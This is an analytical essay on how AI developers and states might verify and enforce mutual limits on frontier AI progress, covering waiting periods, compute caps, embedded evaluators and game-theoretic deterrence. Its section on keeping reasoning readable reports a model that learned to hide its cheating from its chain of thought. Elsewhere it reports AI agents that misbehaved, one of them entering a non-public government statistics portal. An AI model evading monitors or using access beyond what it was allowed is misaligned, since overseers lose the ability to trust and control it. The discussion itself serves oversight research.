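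### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, happens inside companies, so some proposals try to limit it there. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a legal waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model may help improve future ones. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

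Two weeks is easy to state and stands out more than 13 or 17 days. The rest of the rule is less clear. The period starts when training ends, but Nesov infers from the published losses that both companies probably resume training on existing models. If so, it may be hard to identify the day training ended. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier and which research aims at better capabilities.

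No outsider would notice a breach, because an engineer who asks the new model to repair training code on the third day gets the same result as one who asks the old model, though perhaps sooner. The company's own records could show the breach if they link each research job to the model that started it.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate the effects. If developers applied a 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027, full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. A 14-day wait would delay these by about two and four weeks, respectively. He put the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining at two or three days. These estimates are medians from wide distributions and depend heavily on his assumptions about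 how AI speeds up research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a much harsher critic, compared the 14-day offer to driving at 85 km/h instead of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

### Limiting automated research

It is too late for a rule of "no AI in AI research", though it would be as clear as "no gas". Amodei notes that developers have for years used models to write data-filtering code and speed up calculations on their chips. A ban on models that build their successors with no human involvement is at the other extreme. It is also clearly distinct from nearby limits, but a developer could come very close to breaking it without technically doing so, by keeping a few people to approve what the models had decided. Any limit in between raises the questions Schelling asked about "some gas", namely how much, for what, and who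 decides.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider which work a limit on research compute should cover. They concede that the simplest robust definition would count all work by AI companies as capabilities work. A cap on that total would be the easiest to recognize, and rivals might even notice a breach from a company's electricity use. But it would also restrict safety research and service to customers, so they propose a longer definition with exemptions, and would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. Companies could hide research under any of these exemptions, which gives rivals more reason to suspect them.

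*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. Larsen and Dean estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. The effect is much larger than Lifland estimates for waiting periods, but 15% is no more obvious a choice than 10% or 20%, so rivals would almost certainly have to negotiate the percentage.

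It is also hard to tell from results how much research a company has automated. Competitors might notice that a developer's models were improving faster, but more chips or a good idea could have the same effect. METR and Tadepalli disagree, at 80% and less than half, about a company that METR had studied from the inside. In the repeated game, *f* would be close to *p*, as it was for British raids on German gasworks.

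### What rivals learn from outside

Developers watch each other closely, and most of what they can learn falls under a few headings.

| Source | What it reveals | How late | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release dates** | The pace of new products | The same day | Models in internal use |
| **Behaviour of released models** | Capabilities, with hints of size from speed and price | Days after release, often months after training | Unreleased models and training methods |
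| **Satellite images of data centres** | Location, size, cooling and power equipment | Often months before a site opens | What the chips are computing |
| **Chip purchases** | Growth in total compute | Weeks or months, through company accounts and suppliers | Rented or smuggled chips, and how a company uses them |
| **Hiring** | Areas a company plans to expand | Sometimes months in advance | Research done by AI |
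| **Staff moves** | Methods, plans and internal models | When somebody leaves | Whatever happens afterwards |
| **Leaks and whistleblowers** | Potentially anything, including intentions | Unpredictable | Anything insiders keep to themselves |

Data centres are the easiest thing for rivals to watch. In November 2025 Epoch AI began publishing a database of the largest ones, which it compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is visible from above and gives a rough idea of how much power a site can use. But a data centre that trains a new model looks the same as one that answers customers' questions, just as Biopreparat's factories could make vaccines or weapons.

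Hiring is becoming a weaker signal of how much research a rival is doing, because a company that once needed another hundred engineers to double its experiments may now need more chips and more copies of a model instead. Rivals can learn more from employees who change companies, and California does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. But trade-secret law still forbids those employees to take confidential material with them, and what they know goes out of date within months. Neither hiring nor staff moves would help much in detecting a single breach of a 14-day wait, which would be over before anyone had changed jobs. A company that ignored the wait with every new model would be more likely to be caught, because more employees would know.

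Accidents can also reveal what a company is doing. The Hugging Face incident drew attention to systems that OpenAI was using internally, as the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk had drawn attention to a Soviet military plant. But rivals can't rely on accidents, and careful companies will have fewer of them.

Late discovery weakens deterrence, just as the slow American response to the Soviet tests of 1961 did. Suppose a period is one month and rivals always discover a breach after three months, when the next model goes on sale. With the payoffs used earlier, restraint then requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.79, compared with 0.5 if discovery takes a month. If the breach never reaches a product, rivals may never discover it.

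### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's answer is to give outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish some of the relevant information, such as compute and training details, for commercial and security reasons. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can see things that could not be learned in time from satellites or former employees.

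METR published the results on November 5 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence might help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal. It also reported that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations.

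Competitors therefore have to take METR's word for it, which they will probably find harder than the public does. The details that would convince a rival that Anthropic is holding back would often also help the rival catch up. Anthropic fears that inspectors will reveal its strengths to rivals, unlike Khrushchev, who feared that they would discover Soviet weakness. An evaluator whom both sides trust can partly solve this problem by publishing a verdict without the evidence, provided that the question is narrow enough. For example, it could rule on whether anyone used the new model for capabilities research in the first 14 days, but the question of how fast the company is moving is too broad.

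OpenAI announced its own programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. It brought in four organizations on different terms:

| Assessor at OpenAI | Access | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
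| **METR** | Intermediate versions and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| **Transluce** | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased | It may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| **Goodfire** | The internal workings of models | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

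Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce accepts no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research has similar rights to explain publicly the limits it faces, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential to the pilot. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

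Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the programme fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

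What the assessors examine matters more for mutual restraint than these gaps do. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, so the assessors mostly check whether its models behave well and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. They could do both without learning whether OpenAI is keeping to a slower pace. The ban on publishing results about internal models is also a problem, because a rival never learns of a breach that an evaluator sees but may not report, so the evaluator's finding adds nothing to *p* in the repeated game.

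The detection rate, *p*, might not have to be very high. In the earlier example, it had to be about 0.21, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 5% false alarm rate. Six people with access to internal tools could plausibly detect violations of a waiting period at that rate if somebody asked them to check and let them publish the answer, though nobody has measured the actual rate.

A limit on research compute would need something closer to an audit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips, including who started it, what hardware it used and how long it ran. The company would sort the jobs into capabilities research and other uses and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen concede that a basic version could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that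 extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. A company might still rent chips elsewhere, label capabilities research as safety work or lie. Anthropic has made a modest start in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives a first set of figures on AI's share of the company's research, the oversight of its AI agents and its use of compute.

### Companies and countries without evaluators

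Anthropic says that the companies in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it has signed, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could meet that pledge with a few tests shortly before each release. If no evaluator works inside the company, rivals have only the sources in the earlier table, and none of those would show whether it was ignoring a waiting period or automating its research.

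Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, let anyone examine the finished model in detail. Some also publish information about training. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training of its V3 model had taken 2.8 million chip-hours, but the figure left out earlier research and experiments, which a limit on capabilities work would have to cover. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei put coordination with authoritarian governments last among his three steps and acknowledged that their compliance would be hard to verify. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so in his view Chinese compliance is the most important to verify as well as the hardest.

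A secret state project would be even harder to observe. It would not need to sell anything, so rivals would have no release dates or models to test and would depend on satellites, chip shipments and spies. Anthropic's figures make this more worrying because they suggest that a capable model needs fewer chips than outsiders had assumed. A commenter on backslashN's post concluded that covert projects would be easier than the designers of one proposed international agreement had expected. Nesov was less sure. He reasoned that if Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10²⁶. A run of that size occupies 29,000 H100s for 100 days and draws about 40 megawatts. Satellites could look for a site that large, but they could not show what the chips were doing.

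## What a breach would gain an AI developer and what it would cost

An AI developer that catches a rival breaking a limit still has to make the rival regret it. In the Second World War, each side could retaliate with gas if the other used it first. AI developers can retaliate only much more mildly, and they may gain more by breaking a limit first than either side would have gained by using gas first.

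### Retaliation that only restarts the race

A developer that keeps training during a pause risks only that its competitors will resume training too. If they do, it loses the shared benefits of the pause, such as time for safety work, but keeps its computers, models and customers. It then faces the same race it would have faced without the pause, but with a head start.

In the repeated game, this difference lies in P, the payoff in the race that follows a breach. With R = 3, P = 1, δ = 0.9 and no false alarms, restraint requires a detection probability p of at least (T−3)/18, where T is the temptation payoff. If T is 13, rivals have to detect about 56% of breaches. If T is above 21, a developer does better by breaching even if its rivals are certain to notice.

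| Temptation T | p needed if rivals only resume the race | p needed if a detected breach also brings a one-off penalty of 20 | p needed if retaliation hurts as gas would (P = −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 13 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 21 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 30 | impossible | 0.75 | 0.38 |

The last column assumes that suffering an attack without replying would be even worse than −5, so that the threat to reply remains believable.

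How much an AI developer would gain from a breach (T) depends on which limit it breaks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has been advertising a total addressable market of $30 trillion. That is the potential revenue of a whole market, and a developer that ignored a two-week release delay would win very little of it, since it would gain only the extra sales from those weeks. Breaking a limit on automated research could bring a lead that keeps growing, and rivals would be much less likely to notice the breach.

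### Customers, employees and regulators

People other than competitors could impose the penalty in the table's third column. Customers are the least likely to do so, because a breach gives them a better model sooner. There is no clear example of a developer losing customers or recruits because it moved too fast.

Employees have at least shown that they care. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that the employees' July letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Huamani and Chan report that the September endorsements came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI. But asking the government for help is a much weaker step than threatening to quit, and one resignation does not stop a training run.

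Regulators could do a company more damage. In September, according to Berkowitz, members of Congress were begging the House speaker to keep the chamber in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. A company caught breaking its own public promise would strengthen their case. However, the White House did not want the United States to lose its lead over China. A new law would also bind the companies that had kept the limit.

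A broken promise would also embarrass the people who made it. In a post, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls for pacing were "just another bid for regulatory capture". His post made doing nothing more damaging to their reputations, but a secret breach would do no such damage until somebody exposed it.

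The best-documented drawback of a breach comes from haste itself. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. The company has also notified more than 100 organizations of misbehaviour by its AI agents. A developer suffers these setbacks whether or not any rival is watching, so they reduce T directly. But they deter carelessness more than speed, and a developer may believe that it can race without making OpenAI's mistakes.

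### When one round could decide the race

Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If that continues, a small lead may grow by itself, because the developer with the better model can do faster research and build a still better one. At some point its rivals might be unable to catch up, and their threat to resume racing would no longer deter it.

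Recursive self-improvement would therefore act like a last round. It raises T, because one successful breach could be worth more than years of ordinary competition, and it lowers δ, because the rivals may have no future in which to punish each other. If each period carries a 30% chance that the contest ends this way, a discount factor of 0.9 falls to 0.63. With T at 5, rivals would then have to detect 59% of breaches to sustain restraint, up from 11%, and with T at 13 even detecting every breach would not be enough.

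Because nobody knows which month would be the last, restraint need not collapse immediately, as it does in a game with a fixed end. But a developer that expects its rivals to abandon restraint shortly before the decisive moment has a reason to abandon it a little earlier.

A lead in AI is far from certain to be decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essay *The free world must prevail* that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner a military advantage perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances should stop mattering. These are good questions, but answering them may not settle what developers do, because a developer that merely suspects its rival of expecting a decisive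 lead has reason to fear a breach.

### When everybody fears the same disaster

The same process that makes a lead valuable may also make it dangerous. Suppose that whenever anybody races, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which every developer loses 30 points, including any that held back. The expected loss is 3 points, so T (racing alone) falls from 5 to 2, P (both racing) from 1 to −2, and S (holding back alone) from 0 to −3, while joint restraint is still worth 3. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A developer now prefers to hold back if its rival does (3 against 2), but still prefers to race if its rival races (−2 against −3), because holding back alone does not protect it from a disaster that its rival causes. It should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so.

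In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered, and Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes this exchange as the starting point for a model of two firms. Each firm advances its technology at a constant speed until it stops for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the leading firm advances, and disappears once both have stopped.

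When the risk is low relative to the profits from continuing, each firm continues regardless of what the other does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, both stop at or before a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn of each other's stops too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain in this model. A firm that stopped first would lose ground while its rival, not yet aware of the stop, continued and the danger remained.

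Faster detection can sometimes keep both firms from stopping. If each suspects that the other might never stop, quick detection means that each loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before it stops too, and if both wait, neither stops. With very low trust, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster.

Stopping for good is a drastic choice, and AI developers have talked mainly about slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose any speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate of its own, and disaster is possible only while the best model is ahead of it. In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development. There are then three possibilities:

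- If the effective disaster rate from racing is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a pace that matches safety research.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above 1, pacing is stable but a permanent race is not.

At a rate of 0.9, both firms would prefer pacing, but a firm slightly ahead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. This small loss is enough to keep the race going. Faster safety research, greater danger and greater patience all make pacing easier to sustain.

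Fudenberg and Koh also let the firms hide new models until release, so a firm can run ahead in secret during that delay. If the delay is three months and development runs at half speed during safety research, the firm gains a lead worth six weeks of full-speed development before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead through the race that follows. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it. At low risk, pacing would not last even with complete openness, because the firms would rather race.

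These models suggest when restraint is possible, but their units do not correspond to real profits or dates, so they cannot show whether three months is too long. They also assume that both firms know how dangerous the technology is. Real developers disagree about that. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 1% faces a prisoner's dilemma, even if its rival puts the chance at 20% and faces an assurance game.

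Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. They assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, then vary how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be. If both consider it bad enough, both pause. If both fear losing the race more, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, both may want a joint pause but doubt that the other will pause, or the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a joint pause are still limited but improving, and cite expert warnings and opinion polls showing growing concern. The polls are indirect evidence, since the public does not decide whether to train a model.

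### When knowing more about a rival adds danger

Openness has helped restraint in most of the cases so far, but an early model of AI races suggests that it can also weaken restraint. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. Disaster is more likely when the winner has taken less care. A team's enmity measures how bad it considers a rival's safe success, from no worse than its own to as bad as a disaster.

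Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum and capability can vary twice as much as care:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A leader that knows its rivals are far behind can be careful, while one that knows a rival is close must take more risks to stay ahead. The second effect is stronger on average, so knowing rivals' capabilities raises the average risk of disaster, except when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. With two teams, half the maximum enmity and capability varying half as much as care, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both teams know both capabilities. Even then, the chance is lowest, at 50%, when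 neither team knows any capability, including its own.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that learning how close they are can affect states in opposing ways. They may compete less if they learn they are far apart, or harder if they learn they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely, as it might with recursive self-improvement.

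These results do not contradict the case for evaluators, because the teams in these models race only once, cannot make agreements, and have information only about how capable their rivals are. Restraint in a repeated game depends on knowing whether a rival has kept to a limit. If an evaluator confirmed that Anthropic had observed its 14-day wait, that would reassure competitors, but a benchmark score showing that Anthropic was two weeks ahead might make them hurry.

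### Threatening sabotage

States can respond to a breach more harshly than by resuming the race themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an analogue of the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. Fear of sabotage would keep each state from trying.

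In the repeated game, sabotage lets one side injure the other directly, which AI competition otherwise does not. The threat of sabotage may also be believable when the threat of a renewed race fails, because a state that expects to fall permanently behind has little left to lose by attacking.

It is difficult to know when to attack because, unlike with a nuclear explosion, a rival cannot see from outside what a data centre is computing. Suppose T is 13, false alarms occur in 5% of periods, and each alarm leads to sabotage that takes 20 points from each side, followed by a permanent race. The threat of sabotage reduces the detection probability that restraint requires from 0.86 to 0.45, but mistaken attacks also reduce the value of restraint from 13.8 to 7.6, even if nobody ever commits a breach. When the Germans wrongly suspected a gas attack on Kassel, they had time to examine the dead before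 deciding whether to retaliate, but a government that feared a runaway lead might not wait for evidence.

Sabotage also differs in kind from the breach it punishes. Schelling thought that a matching reply shows which act provoked it, but a missile strike on a data centre could be the start of a war, and the victim might respond with missiles of its own. A state that expects sabotage also has a reason to hide its projects, spread them over many sites or bury them, which makes them harder to observe.

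Even a successful attack may only delay the other side's project, because destroying the chips does not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere or what the researchers know. Each side would also benefit from damaging the other's projects even without a breach, so the two would need a second unwritten limit, on sabotage. The threat of attack seems most useful against a very large, visible project by a state that has openly announced its aim, and least useful against the quiet breaches that are hardest to deter in other ways.

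Companies cannot lawfully sabotage competitors, so the threat of sabotage does nothing to keep OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to a mutual limit, even if it helps restrain the United States and China.

### Companies behind the leaders

A pause by the leaders lets other developers catch up unless they pause too, in which case the ranking stays fixed. Karpf observes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow. Mutual restraint is worth less to a company in fifth place than to the leader. If that company's payoff from mutual restraint, R, falls from 3 to 2 and its other payoffs stay the same, its rivals have to detect a third of its breaches to deter it, instead of a ninth.

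*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how 338 people behaved in this position. They played in pairs, and in each round a player chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development advanced the player one step. Unsafe development advanced the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

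The experiment did not support its preregistered hypotheses. Players took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, seeing an opponent choose unsafe development nearly doubled the odds of doing the same in the next round, and players who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. Because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after the original predictions had failed, another experiment should check them. A risky choice in the game could also set back only the player who made it, whereas an AI disaster would hurt rivals too.

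If a developer commits a breach by publishing a model's weights, rivals cannot undo it by making the developer stop, because nobody can recall a published model. Each release also gives every trailing company a better starting point. But releasing a model that is behind the frontier does not breach a limit on frontier capabilities. It mainly shortens the time during which the leaders can go slowly.

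### Can democracies slow down by more than their lead?

Amodei accepted in his September essay, in a passage Berkowitz quotes, that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead" of US companies over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. If the companies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Sacks and others drew a stronger conclusion, that slowing down simply lets adversaries without such scruples catch up. Berkowitz added that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

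Amodei's claim is arithmetically correct if Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If American developers are six months ahead and drop to half speed, while Chinese developers advance at the old American speed, China catches up after a year. By then, the Americans are six months behind where they would have been at full speed. A milder slowdown could last longer before China caught up, but it would still delay American progress by six months in total.

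This ceiling is a problem for Amodei's own plan. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but Parrack puts the American lead in research at only a few months. If both are right, pacing by democracies alone would gain only a fraction of the time Amodei wants.

Parrack replies that months are the wrong measure of a lead. By his estimate, the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research does not speed up in proportion to compute, he estimates that the American lab would progress about 1.9 times as fast if both labs had equally capable models. It could therefore give up some of its lead, then match China's speed with part of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. Even if the two countries' models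 were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

This advantage could shrink. Parrack himself considers the possibility that China pools its compute while American companies cannot, or that export controls on chips fail during a slowdown. Anthropic also says democracies have a substantial lead in compute and warns against squandering it. If better algorithms now drive most progress, as Kaplan argues, a rival with fewer chips may be able to stay closer behind than one would expect from the ratio, particularly if it can copy the algorithms.

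Copying also weakens the assumption behind the arithmetic. If Chinese developers learn from American models, steal their weights or copy their methods, they owe part of their speed to American work, and an American slowdown would slow them too. A lead that can be stolen overnight is not worth many months. Parrack argues that pacing would give American labs time to improve their security, though he notes that they are not on course to withstand a state's spies and would probably need help.

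The absence of a slowdown in China is weaker evidence than Sacks assumes. In the *Cooperating against Catastrophe* model, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so a firm that is behind races to catch up even when both firms are following the pacing strategy, and slows down once it draws level. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, similarly find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, but their result is different for highly hostile rivals.

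Much therefore depends on what Chinese developers would do at the frontier, where they would face the same danger of losing control. If they also feared it, the Americans could let them catch up without starting an unrestrained race; otherwise, Sacks would be right that restraint had only given away the lead. Official statements are weak evidence of what they would do. According to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), President Xi said at his September summit with President Trump that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity. China's leaders might have no more confidence in American restraint than Sacks has in theirs.

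Amodei's more modest argument is that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. That is plausible for a short slowdown, but a long one would still require China to slow down too.

### The US–China incident channel

On September 20, 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says it would cover incidents that threaten national security, and cites experts who saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

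Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next due by November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. China confirmed this the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

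The channel imposes no limits and gives neither government a way to check the other's laboratories, so it hardly raises the chance of detecting a hidden breach. It could reduce false alarms, as the Gavrilov channel did when the CIA asked whether the KGB had killed the CIA's station chief. Parrack recounts that OpenAI's agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia during the summer. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack, and a quick explanation through the channel could have prevented a reprisal.

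A government can also lie through such a channel, and its answer is unreliable if it does not know what its own companies' agents have done. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement, and they argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who first use the channel in a crisis would not have learned when to believe the other side.

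## How far AI developers have held back so far

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some training, though not necessarily because of each other. Governments, meanwhile, have barely begun to discuss AI accidents with one another.

Researchers at AI developers had already asked all developers to keep a useful safety practice, and several companies had written down what they would do if competitors were less careful.

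### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Most leading models work through a problem in written text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper by Tomek Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several research institutes, urged developers to keep this text readable because it can show that a model is planning to cheat or deceive. They warned that developers could lose this advantage by rewarding models for reasoning that looks good, or by building models that reason in numbers instead of words. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor the reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train models.

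The clearest rule would be never to reward or penalize a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, but even well-meaning developers have broken it. Before the appeal, DeepSeek had rewarded its R1 model for reasoning in a single language, which made the text easier to read. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models.

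Competitors learned of this because Anthropic published it. They could hardly have discovered it themselves, since Anthropic mostly shows customers summaries of the reasoning. A company that expected retaliation would be unlikely to publish this, and there is no public sign that any competitor responded by training on its own models' reasoning.

A developer also has a selfish reason to keep the norm. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that when they penalized a model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A company that breaks the norm may therefore lose its own warning system. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded its use of automated monitors, which read models' reasoning where it is available. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing they need at roughly 20% of the computing they monitor.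 OpenAI would have reason to keep the reasoning readable even if Anthropic did not, so the norm is weak evidence of reciprocity.

### Clauses about less careful rivals

Large developers publish safety frameworks that describe the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Some of these frameworks allow weaker safeguards if competitors are less careful. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of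 the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required it to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge, partly because an executive saw no sense in one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in version 3.0 of the policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

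GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old pledge also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could have forced it to take costly measures or even pause. The new policy begins with measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to adopt to keep catastrophic risks low.

Anthropic retained a promise to delay dangerous models, but according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, the promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Only a company that is far ahead would have to hold back under this rule, so if two closely matched companies both adopted it, neither would have to delay anything. Amodei wrote in November that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

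These clauses let a company do less in response to its rivals' behaviour, but none commits it to do more if a competitor becomes more careful. They are also a poor deterrent, because a company that relaxes its own safeguards does little harm to the rival that provoked it. Anthropic's February change, which weakened its commitments, is nevertheless the clearest case of a developer saying that its rivals' behaviour had altered its own.

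In June Anthropic also said it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

### What each step cost in 2026

| Step | What it gave up | For how long | Who outside could confirm it | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **July:** employees' statement | Nothing | – | Anyone could read it | Companies took up the word "pacing" |
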